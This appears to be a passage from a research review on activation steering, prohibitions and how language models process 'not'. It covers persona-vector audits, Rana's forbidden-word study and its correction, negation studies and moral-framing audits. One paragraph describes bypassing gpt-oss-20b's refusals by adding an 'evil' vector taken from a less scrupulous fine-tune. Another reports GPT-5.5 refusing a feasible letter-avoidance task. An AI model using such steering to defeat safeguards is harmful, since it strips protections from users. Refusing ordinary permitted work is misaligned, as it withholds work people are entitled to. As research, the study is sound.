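Some traits hardly respond to steering at any strength. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi audited 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It was "intractable" if it started below 70 and steering did not raise it, or if they could not make a usable vector.

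In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. The usual method failed for the remaining trait, "evil", because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples. This is a weakness of making vectors from prompts, since there is nothing to subtract if the model doesn't follow the prompt.

The natural traits, such as patience and pursuit of a goal, had little room to rise, so their small gains don't show that they are hard to change. The audit tested only upward steering, so it doesn't show how many traits steering could suppress, which matters more to a developer who wants to remove a habit.

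Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, using all 171 pairs of 19 general traits at the highest strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 67, one stayed strong while the other dropped, and in the remaining 40, all of them pairs of steerable traits, both dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that thinking of persona vectors as a set of sliders is misleading. Feng and colleagues had found that personality vectors combined well, but their evidence came from a few selected combinations.

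Refusing to write examples did not fully protect gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model. Its average evil score then reached about 62 out of 100, although it still sometimes refused after reasoning about the request. The ability to edit a model's activations can be used to make it more dangerous as well as safer.

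### Long conversations and access

A developer can add a vector at every token, so steering might hold up better than an instruction far back in the conversation. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested this in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, using vectors for occupations such as lawyer and professor.

In single answers from Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the share that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as with a prompt that assigned the role. On questions within the role's field, however, the prompt succeeded 80.0% of the time and steering 55.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering added at most 7 percentage points and stayed about 20 points behind the prompt, even though the steering vectors were stable and easy to tell apart.

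Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found no detectable difference in how fast the steered and prompted roles faded over 30 turns with Qwen. They had only 18 conversations per condition, so they could have missed a modest advantage for steering. In Llama the steered role did fade more slowly, but it was much weaker to begin with, so it had less room to fade.

Editing activations also requires access that most people don't have. Karvonen and Marks found biases in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could test their edit only on open models. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was among the most capable or had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. They describe making capping work in commercial products as an open problem. The companies that own the leading models could apply such edits, but a business that uses one through an ordinary chat service normally can't.

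The other way to change a model from inside is to train it further. According to Lambert, fine-tuning a model on examples of a personality has proved more robust than prompting and has outperformed activation steering. But it takes data, computing power and time, so a developer can't adjust the result between answers as easily as they can change the strength of a vector.

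## Whether naming a forbidden word makes it more likely

Steering and fine-tuning let a developer discourage something without naming it in the prompt, which matters much more if naming a forbidden word makes it more likely. The most direct test is Rana's study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which compares a word's probability with and without a prohibition. Rana posted the study in January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 26 November. The corrected version keeps the subtitle "Why Negative Constraints Backfire", but its results support a different conclusion.

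### The same questions with and without the prohibition

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each call for one word, with 500 from each of five groups: idioms, facts, everyday knowledge, creative sentences and deliberately strange ones. In a typical prompt, the model completes "The capital of France is", with or without an instruction not to use "Paris". Qwen answered each prompt with the prohibition 16 times, which gave 40,000 answers.

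The model broke the rule in 5% of answers when the word's baseline probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Rana fitted a curve to the results, where P0 is the baseline probability:

violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a word with a baseline of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the curve gives a violation rate of about 6%. For a baseline of 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%.

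The prohibition fails much more often when the model was already likely to use the word, but it still reduces the word's use. If the model would use the word 90% of the time without the instruction, a violation rate of 39% means the instruction cut its use by more than half.

The curve rises above the baseline only for words whose starting probability is below about 0.06. In that range, the probabilities themselves are a better guide than the curve, whose shape forces it to give a rate of about 5% even for a word with no chance of appearing.

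### The average effect

For this part of the analysis, Rana counted each prompt once, as a failure if the model used the forbidden word and as a success if it did not. The prohibition had raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes.

That comes to about 168 failures and 244 successes, so by the strict definition, naming the word backfired on about 16% of all prompts. But the model still obeyed in most of those cases, and some of the increases may be trivial, since a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts.

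The size of the change depended heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline probability | Outcome | Prompts | Average change in the word's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Success | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Failure | 62 | +0.41 |
| 0.8 or more | Success | 465 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 or more | Failure | 438 | −0.19 |

A developer deciding whether to add a prohibition doesn't know in advance which prompts will fail, so they need the average over both failures and successes. The two averages below were calculated from the table; Rana doesn't report them.

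High baseline: (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) ÷ 903 = a fall of about 0.56

Low baseline: (942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41) ÷ 1,004 = a rise of about 0.007

The prohibition greatly reduced the model's use of likely words, although the model still broke it almost half the time. On average, it did not reduce the use of unlikely words. The small rise for unlikely words is too uncertain to count as a backfire, because the result depends on just 62 prompts and rounding in the published figures alone means the rise could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.012.

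The low average also hides that the word became slightly less likely on about 94% of these prompts and much more likely on the other 6%.

### Why failures look so different from successes

Rana puts more weight on another comparison, among prompts with similar baselines. In these, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.65). Part of this gap comes from the way the prompts were sorted, so it does not by itself show that something different happens inside the model when it fails.

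Failures would show weaker suppression than successes even if the model processed every prohibition in the same way and the results varied for unrelated reasons. Suppose a word has a baseline probability of 0.9, and the model always gives its most probable answer, as it does in one part of Rana's published code. If the word's probability stays above 0.5 after the prohibition, the model still gives that word, so the prompt fails and the suppression is below 0.4. The prompt can succeed only if the probability falls to 0.5 or less, which means suppression of at least 0.4.

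Similarly, a word that starts with a probability below 0.2 will rarely become the model's answer unless something raises that probability, so a group made up only of failures will contain mostly rises. Those 62 prompts are real cases, but they are the worst of 1,004, so their average rise of 0.41 is weak evidence of what a prohibition usually does to an unlikely word.

Rana matched the baselines, so failures and successes start from similar probabilities. This removes one source of unfairness from the comparison, but not the effect of sorting cases by their result.

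### How priming came to account for 87.5% of failures

In the first version of the study, Rana counted 504 failures and attributed 441 of them (87.5%) to priming. Rana calculated a "priming index" for each prompt by subtracting the model's attention to the words "do not" from its attention to the forbidden word. A failure counted as priming if the index was positive or if the prohibition had raised the forbidden word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete the idiom "By the ___" without using "book". The model gave the forbidden word 0.30 of its attention and the negation 0.11, then answered "book".

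The other 63 failures counted as "override", meaning that the prohibition lowered the word's probability but the model's last layers raised it again. Rana concluded that naming the word was the main risk and advised developers not to name it.

The figure was easy to repeat. Rana's code page included it in the key findings and the project's short description, and a June 2026 copy of the page on another website still showed it. The paper was not corrected for more than ten months.

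The first version had reported the attention pattern only for failures. The corrected version also included successes, and the pattern appeared in 93% of them, compared with 90% of failures. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes, so a prompt that shows the pattern has about a 24% chance of being a failure, compared with 25% for any prompt. Knowing that the model attended more to "book" than to "do not" therefore barely helps predict whether it will answer "book".

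This makes sense, because "do not" doesn't specify which word to avoid. The first version included the caveat that attention weights don't directly show how a model uses information, but still described the pattern as a sign of priming.

A change in the word's probability is more informative. Using the corrected percentages, the model failed on about 41% of the prompts where the prohibition raised the word's probability, compared with 22% of the rest. Some of that difference is again to be expected, since a more probable word is more likely to be the answer. But the probability rose in at most 27% of failures, so priming strong enough to outweigh the prohibition can't explain most of them.

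The correction changed several other results:

- The violation rate fell from 9% to 5% at low baselines and from 46% to 44% at high ones.
- The number of prompts with a baseline below 0.2 fell from 1,193 to 1,004.
- The first version reported that suppression was 4.4 times weaker in failures, but the corrected one compares failures and successes with similar baselines.
- Attention in the last layers now opposes the forbidden word less in failures than in successes, where the first version had found the opposite.

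At least one of the original examples must have been wrong. Its prompt asked for Brazil's currency and forbade the word "Real". The first version reported that the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.92, to 0.82. That would require a starting probability of 1.74, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1.

### What happens in the last six layers

Rana found that failures and successes diverge in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Researchers can calculate how much each layer's attention and feed-forward network raise or lower the score of a given word. In these last layers, the feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's score and attention lowered it. In failures, the feed-forward networks raised the score more and attention lowered it less.

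One plausible explanation is that the feed-forward networks supply the answer the model learned in training, such as "Paris", while attention brings in the instruction not to use it. In the first version, attention in the final layer appeared to oppose the forbidden word more strongly in failures, lowering its score by 0.132, compared with 0.048 in successes. The corrected results show weaker opposition in failures than in successes. Rana now describes most failures as cases where suppression never takes effect in the last layers.

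These measurements have the same weakness as the comparison of probabilities. When the model outputs the forbidden word, some parts of the model must have raised that word's score or failed to lower it, so finding such parts is no surprise. To test whether the late layers cause the result, Rana used activation patching, which involves running the model on two prompts, copying the activations at one layer from one run into the other, and seeing how the answer changes.

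The first version copied activations from runs without the prohibition into runs with it, for 769 prompts with high baselines. Copying into layers 0 to 22 made the forbidden word less likely, and copying into the last four layers made it more likely, but by at most 0.07. That increase should have looked too small. After the last layer, the model only converts its activations into probabilities, so copying all the activations there should restore all the probability that the prohibition had removed, which averages about 0.56 for such words in the corrected data.

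The corrected version reports that the late layers carry the effect of the instruction in both directions. This is better causal evidence than the attention scores, because the experiment changes the computation and measures the effect. But some of the result is guaranteed, since activations close to the output already contain most of the answer. Patching whole layers can show that the instruction's effect has reached a certain depth without identifying the earlier step that produced it.

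### Other models and longer answers

The study covers one small model, which Rana ran in a compressed form that stores the weights less precisely. Most of the questions also have one clearly correct answer, so a model told not to say "Paris" can't both obey and answer correctly. A person asked to name the capital of France without saying "Paris" might reasonably say it anyway. Ordinary prohibitions, such as one on mentioning a competitor, usually leave plenty of good answers.

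The prompts with low baselines may also be unusually hard to make sense of. One asked the model to fill the gap in a nearly meaningless sentence about a flame that consumes part of its shadow, and forbade the word "most". When the context gives few clues to the missing word, a word in the instruction may be the strongest clue available. If many of the 62 rises came from prompts like this, they would be a poor guide to what happens with sensible requests.

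There is no known replication of the comparison on a larger model, but other experiments cover parts of the question. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen model on 40 questions that call for a full explanation. When they told it not to use "the", it obeyed in 99.2% of 120 answers. Without that instruction, almost any long English answer would contain "the", yet the model obeyed far more reliably than it did in the one-word test.

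It did so partly by writing much less. On ten of the questions, answers without "the" averaged 16% of the usual length. An explanation of vaccines shrank from 402 words to 55. A shorter answer gives a forbidden word fewer chances to appear, but 55 words of ordinary English would still contain "the" about three times, so the instruction must also have suppressed the word itself.

A prohibition can do serious harm even when the forbidden word never appears, because the answer can lose content. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let the model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without "the", the rewrite kept 79% of the length. The model could therefore write a full answer under the rule, but it didn't when given the rule and the question together. Banning single words or punctuation marks made answers less comprehensive in all the instruction-trained models they tested,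 including one with 70 billion weights.

One of their results is worth following up. Qwen obeyed a ban on commas in 97.5% of answers but a ban on semicolons in only 83.3%, although semicolons are much rarer in ordinary writing. To tell whether the semicolon ban backfired, we would need to know how often Qwen uses semicolons without it. If fewer than 16.7% of its normal answers contain one, the ban made semicolons more likely.

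The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues does include a baseline, for Italian descriptions of up to 30 words. The table shows the share of descriptions that contained at least one forbidden word exactly as printed on the card.

| Model | Without the list of forbidden words | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no step-by-step reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% |
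| GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% |

Descriptions whose only violations were related forms of the forbidden words also became less common in all three cases, falling from 12.3% to 4.6% for Gemma, for example, so the models did not simply switch to those forms. As in the high-baseline results for Qwen, the prohibition worked well against words the model often uses.

Evidence on rarer words is harder to find. In the study by Ramnauth and Scassellati, Llama-3.1-8B named a concept in 10.0% of answers when the prompt did not mention it. When the prompt prohibited the concept, the reported rate was zero, but that figure covers only 375 of 408 answers. If all 33 missing answers were violations, the true rate was about 8%. In that case the prohibition did not backfire, but the rate is too close to 10.0% to show that it helped. The result is much like Qwen's average for unlikely words.

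The same study included a control in which the prompt prohibited something unrelated, such as flowers. The model then named the original concept in 12.3% of answers, which is not clearly different from the baseline. A prohibition therefore had little effect on words it didn't mention.

The Pink Elephant results for GPT-4 and Freeburg's em dash results suggest that prohibitions also reduce the forbidden behavior in larger models. This was true even for GPT-5.4, which rarely used em dashes without the prohibition. The rebound scores from Mann and colleagues can't be used in this comparison because they lack a baseline without the prohibition.

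Sometimes a forbidden item appears because the model talks about the rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on requests to write without a certain letter. In 46 of its 146 failures, Claude 4.7 Opus used the letter while restating the rule. In 50 of its 58 failures, GPT-5.5 refused the task and used the letter while explaining why it wasn't feasible. A simple search for the letter would count all of these cases as violations, but none of them shows that the prohibition made the letter more likely in the text the user wanted.

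*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026), from a physics education project, gives the clearest report of backfire in longer text. The project's agent questions students without telling them whether they are right, so it must not praise correct answers. The developers first gave it a list of phrases it must never use, and praise increased. They replaced the list with a few permitted openings and the principle that the agent's reply to a correct answer should be indistinguishable from its reply to a wrong one. In a test designed to draw out praise, none of the revised agent's 16 replies contained any.

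Priming would produce this pattern, and a list of typical phrases may well convey a tone of voice better than a single word. But the project did not run a controlled comparison or report praise rates with and without the list. The successful version also changed several things at once by removing the phrases, stating a clearer rule and supplying alternatives. With only 16 replies, all without praise, the true praise rate could still be as high as about 20%.

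### A test with four conditions

These experiments leave open whether naming a word can outweigh a prohibition when the word was unlikely to begin with. A better test would put the same request into four versions, which differ only in one added sentence. For a request to name a colour for a scarf, with "teal" as the forbidden word, they might be:

| Condition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| No mention | The shop closes at five today. |
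| Neutral mention | The word "teal" has four letters. |
| Prohibition | Do not use the word "teal". |
| Positive rewording | Choose a shade of red or yellow. |

The neutral mention is the condition that existing studies lack. Ramnauth and Scassellati had a condition that mentioned the concept, but it asked the model to include it. A neutral mention separates the effect of seeing the word from the effect of being told to avoid it:

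prohibition − no mention = (neutral mention − no mention) − (neutral mention − prohibition)

Each term is the word's probability in that condition. The left side is the net effect, which is positive if the prohibition backfires. The first bracket is priming, and the second is the amount that "do not" takes away. Suppose "teal" has a probability of 0.02 with no mention, 0.12 after a neutral mention and 0.10 after the prohibition. Priming adds 0.10 and "do not" removes only 0.02, so the net effect is an increase of 0.08. If the neutral mention had left the probability at 0.02, priming could not explain the increase, and researchers would have to look for a cause in the prohibition itself.

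The positive rewording would show whether a developer can do better by not naming the word. It can't isolate the effect of naming, because "red or yellow" also rules out blue, green and every other colour. A second rewording, such as "Choose a colour other than teal", would help because it names the word without using "do not".

The sentences being compared should be about the same length and name the word in about the same place. Zhan and colleagues found that making a positive instruction longer reduced compliance by 6.7 percentage points, and that moving the key phrase later reduced it much more. Position also matters for measurements inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati's prohibitions ended with the concept, as in "Do not mention white bear", while their requests named it earlier. When they measured activations at the last token of the prompt, the concept's detection score in an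 early layer was 0.67 after a prohibition and 0.37 after a request. That difference may only reflect how recently the model had read the concept's name.

Researchers would need to choose words with a wide range of baseline probabilities, perhaps from 0.01 to 0.95, and report every prompt in each range without sorting by outcome. If they estimate baselines by counting words in generated answers, they should choose the words using one set of answers and measure the baselines again in another. Otherwise, some words will look rare in the first set by chance and seem to become more common later, whatever the prompt contains.

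The test should include questions with several good one-word answers, paragraphs, and long conversations, on both small models and current large ones. For longer answers, researchers should also record the length and count restatements of the rule separately.

Researchers should put most of their effort into rare words, where the evidence is weakest and where naming a word has the most room to increase its use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of answers containing the word, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,100 independent answers in each condition.

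## Whether models misread "not" or read it and fail to obey

Comparing answers with and without a prohibition can show that the prohibition failed, but not why. A model that writes "teal" after being told not to may have misread the instruction as little more than a mention of teal. Or it may have processed "not" correctly and made the word less likely, but not enough to change the answer.

These two faults need different remedies. Clearer wording or training on negated sentences might help a model that misreads "not". Clearer wording would do little for a model that suppresses the forbidden word too weakly. That model needs stronger suppression, which could come from training that requires a larger correction or from editing its activations.

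Suppose a model would write a word with a probability of 0.95 without the prohibition. If it overlooks "not", the probability stays near 0.95. If it reads "not" but suppresses the word only weakly, the probability might fall to 0.60. The model would usually write the word in either case, so researchers have to measure the probabilities or look inside the model to tell which happened. Early models such as BERT seemed to overlook "not", while Rana's late-layer results for Qwen suggest weak suppression.

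### Questions that ask for a wrong answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues at Seoul National University tested how well eight recent models handle "not". They asked the models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be a good answer to the second question. The full set has about 105,000 pairs. Some ask for facts, some require reasoning from supplied text, and some are about images. The negated versions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

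The researchers kept only the cases where a model answered the plain question correctly, then counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated one.

| Model | Answers repeated despite the negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.4% |

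The problem therefore isn't limited to small or old models. But when the models changed their answer, they gave the right kind of answer, such as another city for a question about a capital, 87% to 98% of the time. That would be unlikely if "not" had merely disrupted their output.

None of these results shows the negation making the answer more likely. The researchers selected cases where the model had given the answer to the plain question, so the baseline was 100% and the negation could only lower it.

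Models were generally more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, even though knowing for certain that Madrid is the capital should make it easier to avoid saying "Madrid". The strength of this pattern varied between models. Rana similarly found that prohibitions fail more often on words with a high baseline probability.

### How a model finds another answer

Yoon and colleagues traced the process most closely in Gemma-3-12B, where they found that a negation shifts the middle-layer activations in a similar direction whatever the question is about. When the model had successfully changed its answer, they subtracted the average shift from its activations. It then went back to its original answer up to 48.6% of the time, compared with about 5% without the edit. At the layers they compared, the same edit had much less effect in Qwen3.5-9B and no measurable effect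 in Llama, so this part of the explanation is best supported for Gemma.

Three things happen after that change:

- Some attention heads attend less to words such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category.
- Some neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, raise the scores of favoured alternatives such as "Paris".

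The neurons tend to promote the same few alternatives whatever the original answer was. If a model's usual alternative is "Paris", this works for "What is not the capital of Spain?" but causes trouble with "What is not the capital of France?" Gemma-3-12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when the original answer was not its usual alternative, and in only 34.2% when it was.

When the model repeated its answer despite the negation, the same internal changes occurred but were weaker. In one attention head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the negation worked, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. This difference also appeared within single questions where one wording of the negation worked and another failed.

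Sorting cases by their result is likely to produce some difference of this kind, so the researchers also intervened in the models. They took about 600 failures by Gemma-3-12B and doubled the changes that the negation had produced in 256 neurons. The model's answer changed in 41% of these cases. When they strengthened both attention heads and neurons in four models, the answer changed in between 33% and 46% of failures. Altering randomly chosen parts of Gemma-3-12B changed the answer in fewer than 2%.

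This is good evidence that weak suppression causes many of the failures. More than half remain unexplained, though a larger push might have changed some of those too. The researchers also expected the heads that retrieve the original answer to support it more strongly in failures, which would have explained the link with confidence, but they found no sign of this in any of the four models.

### Training a stronger push

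If suppression is too weak, training a model to exaggerate its own response to "not" should help. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B. For each pair of questions, they calculated target scores for the possible answers:

target = score without "not" + β × (score with "not" − score without "not")

When β is 1, the target is the model's current score for the negated question. Larger values of β exaggerate the change. The researchers increased β until another answer outscored the original answer by at least the original's former lead, so a more confident answer required a larger correction.

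Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7. Madrid still scores higher, so the model repeats it. To turn Madrid's original 4-point lead into a 4-point lead for Paris, those changes must be multiplied by a β of about 2.67, which gives Madrid 4.67 and Paris 8.67. The researchers then trained the model to match targets calculated this way.

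After this training, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the kind of question used in training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other kinds. The average score on four general tests fell by less than half a point.

The size of the gain is uncertain, however. When the paper splits the results by whether the original answer was the model's favourite fallback, the shares rise only from 53.2% to 67.1% in one group and from 34.2% to 40.2% in the other. Every case belongs to one of these groups, so the figures are hard to reconcile with the overall ones unless the researchers averaged them differently.

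The method exaggerates whatever change "not" makes to the model's scores, without telling the model which alternative to give. If "not" left the scores unchanged, the method would have nothing to exaggerate. Its success therefore supports the idea that the model already registers the negation, but doesn't prove it, because the training may also have improved the model's understanding of negated questions.

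### Whether the models took "not" for a slip

Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a helpful person might assume a typo and answer "Madrid". If models do the same, the repeated answers come from a reasonable guess about what the user meant, rather than from misreading or weak suppression.

Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen every negated question for grammar, clarity and whether the negation applied to the whole question, and they discarded about 17%. Three of the researchers also rated a sample of 240, and all three judged 98.75% of these to be unambiguous. But they told the model not to reject a question for being unusual, and nobody rated how natural the questions were, so a clear question could still look like a mistake.

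The slip explanation also fits some of the other findings. It predicts more repetition when the model is confident, because people are quickest to correct an error when the intended question is obvious. A model that partly discounted the word "not" might show the same internal changes in a weaker form.

That explanation fits less well with the test's unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". A sentence can easily begin this way, for instance to correct someone. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to 56.4% of these prompts and Claude Sonnet 5 to 49.0%, both worse than their averages across all the questions. "By no means" is also hard to type by accident, but the main results combine all four wordings, so they don't show how the models handled that one.

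A direct test would add a sentence telling the model that the negation is intentional. If the repeated answers then mostly disappeared, the slip explanation would be right. Rana's prohibitions come close to this test, since nobody writes "do not use the word" by mistake. Qwen still often broke them when the word had a high baseline probability, though most of those questions had only one correct answer.

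### A response that does not reach the answer

Other evidence comes from sentences in which "not" has an obvious purpose. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the models' scores for two possible next words, one that fits the sentence with "not" and one that fits it without "not".

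The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of prompts without "not", but in only 45% to 58% of prompts with it, about what they would get by guessing. Judged by their answers alone, the models seem to have misread the sentences.

The researchers then asked whether "not" moved the scores in the right direction, even when the wrong word stayed ahead. Suppose "frog" leads "mammal" by 3 points without "not" and by 1 point with it. The model still answers "frog", but "not" has cut its lead by two thirds. The models' scores moved in the right direction for 95% to 98% of the pairs.

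The measure is lenient because it counts a tiny shift in the right direction as much as a large one. But Zhou and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that the middle layers weaken the negated idea and also add information. In over 80% of the examples, attention in those layers brought in information that favoured words fitting the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". This suggests that the models had processed the "not".

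The researchers attribute the wrong answers to attention in later layers, which relies on simple associations between words. "Amphibian" often appears near "frog", so these layers raise the score of "frog" whether or not the sentence contains "not". To test this, the researchers stopped attention in the later layers from drawing on most of the prompt. The share of correct answers to negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69% in all six models, though about a third of the answers were still wrong. These figures come from the starting layer that worked best for each model, which makes the result look slightly better.

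Late attention had the opposite effect in Rana's experiment, where it lowered the forbidden word's score. The prompts may explain the difference, since Rana's named the exact word to avoid, whereas "not an amphibian" requires the model to infer that "frog" is ruled out. The two models that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely had also not been trained to follow instructions such as prohibitions.

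Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to a competing process, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. In both accounts, the models register "not" but something else determines the answer. A developer could weaken the competing process if Zhou and colleagues are right, or strengthen the correction if Yoon and colleagues are.

### "Don't think about aquariums"

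The experiment closest to the original white bear study comes from Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models to copy a short sentence and write nothing else. The prompt also told the model either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while it wrote, or not to think about it.

To measure the effect, Lindsey made a vector for each word. The vector for "aquariums" was the model's activations after a request to talk about aquariums, minus the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then calculated the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline.

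In every model tested, the trace of the word was stronger when the prompt said "think about" than when it said "don't think about", so the models must have processed "don't", at least in part. There was a similar difference between promising a reward for thinking about the word and threatening a punishment for it. Statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" made much less difference or none, so the effect depends on the request and not just on a negative word near "aquariums".

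In most of the models, however, the trace stayed above the baseline even when the prompt said "don't". This resembles the white bear effect, but it isn't a backfire, because the model copied the same sentence under both instructions. The trace shows only what was active inside the model. Part of it may come from the prompt mentioning "aquariums", since the baseline words did not appear in the prompt.

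A trace in a middle layer can also disappear before it affects the output. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the study, the trace faded to the baseline by the last layer, even when the prompt told them to think about the word. In the Claude 3 models, the trace was still above the baseline in the last layer, where it is more likely to affect the next word.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrary result from Kowalski and others (2026), who found that a concept was no easier to detect when a model was told not to think about it than when the prompt never mentioned it. The two studies differ on whether any trace of the concept remains after a "don't", but models responded to the word in both.

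### Moral judgements with "should not"

The strongest apparent evidence of misreading comes from two audits of models' ethical judgements, both first released in January 2026. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, and *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 23. Both used 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from a permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with a statement such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

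To compare the two versions, Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. The table shows the share of answers that counted as support.

| Models | 16-model audit, "should" | 16-model audit, "should not" | 23-model audit, "should" | 23-model audit, "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 77% | 29% | 80% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 25% | 40% |
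| Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 31% | 27% |

A model that answers consistently should score about the same on both versions. The commercial models' scores were fairly close on average, while the small open models seemed to reverse their positions completely. The two audits use the same dilemmas and many of the same models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The scoring makes the change look stranger than it is. In the 16-model audit, the small models disagreed with 76% of the "should" statements and 77% of the "should not" statements, so the word "not" made almost no difference to how often they disagreed.

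Agreement bias, a tendency to say yes to whatever the user proposes, can't explain this, because it would make a model agree with both versions, and these models agreed with neither. The Chinese models did lean slightly toward agreement. They agreed with 37% of the "should" statements and 79% of the "should not" ones, for a total of 116%, whereas a model with consistent opinions would total 100%.

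The small models might have overlooked "not" and rejected the action each time, or they might have tended to answer "disagree" whatever the statement was. The robbery case counts against the first explanation. The small models agreed with "should rob" 52% of the time, so if they had overlooked "not", they would have agreed with "should not rob" about as often, but they never did. US commercial models agreed with "should not rob" only 2% of the time, although they also rejected "should rob" in 60% of their answers.

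Elkins and Chun's own scoring doesn't support their view that another case is clear evidence of small models ignoring "not". In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models were scored as supporting the action 100% of the time in both versions. This means they agreed that he should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent.

The forced choice explains much of the apparent surge in support. For the 16-model audit, two trained annotators read 198 responses, including the reasons the models gave, and sorted them into five categories instead of two. Of the 102 responses that had counted as support, 39 did not really support the action, including 25 in which the model argued against it. After this correction, estimated support across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", so the surge disappeared.

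A model might also reject "should not" because it considers the action acceptable but not required. That position is coherent, but only one of the 198 responses took it.

The small open models gave verdicts that contradicted their reasoning in 21 of 66 responses (32%), compared with 3% to 5% for the commercial groups. The format required models to give the verdict before the reasons. To oppose a robbery, a model had to agree with a negative statement. The small models seem to have had trouble with this step, which is a failure to handle "not", but a narrower failure than approving of robbery.

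Reasoning before answering might help, though the evidence is mixed. For each dilemma, Elkins and Chun measured the largest gap in support between any two of four wordings. The gap averaged 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points for the version with reasoning. In the 23-model audit, they found smaller gains in other model families, and reasoning sometimes made answers less consistent.

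These audits test how models judge statements, not whether they obey prohibitions, and Elkins and Chun say they did not test whether one predicts the other. Results for Gemma-3-4B suggest performance on the two tasks can differ widely. It was among the least consistent models in both audits, and it repeated 60.9% of its answers in the Seoul study. Yet in the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues, it rarely used a forbidden word once it had the list. To avoid a listed word, a model only has to make that word less likely, whereas to judge a negated statement it has to work out what the statement implies and then choose the right verdict.

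## Whether prompting and internal intervention are rivals

If a model registers "not" but suppresses the forbidden word too weakly, a developer could strengthen the prompt or edit the activations directly. A prompt can only affect an answer by changing the activations, so the main question is how the two kinds of change differ, although most comparisons treat the methods as competitors.

Researchers can measure what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had models answer questions with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as one asking for flattery. They then ran the same questions and answers through the model without the instruction and compared the activations at each token:

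change at a token = activations with the instruction − activations without it

In this sense a prompt is a kind of steering, with a different vector for every token, layer and conversation. The model computes these vectors from the text, whereas a developer steering a model normally has to choose a vector and its strength in advance.

### Pushing some tokens harder than others

Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. When the instruction was to be sycophantic, the largest changes came at sentence markers and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. Standard steering changes the activations equally at every token, including those that don't affect whether the answer is flattering.

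They therefore designed a form of steering that sets its own strength at each token:

h′ = h + a·λ(h)·v, with λ(h) = max(0, h·w + c)

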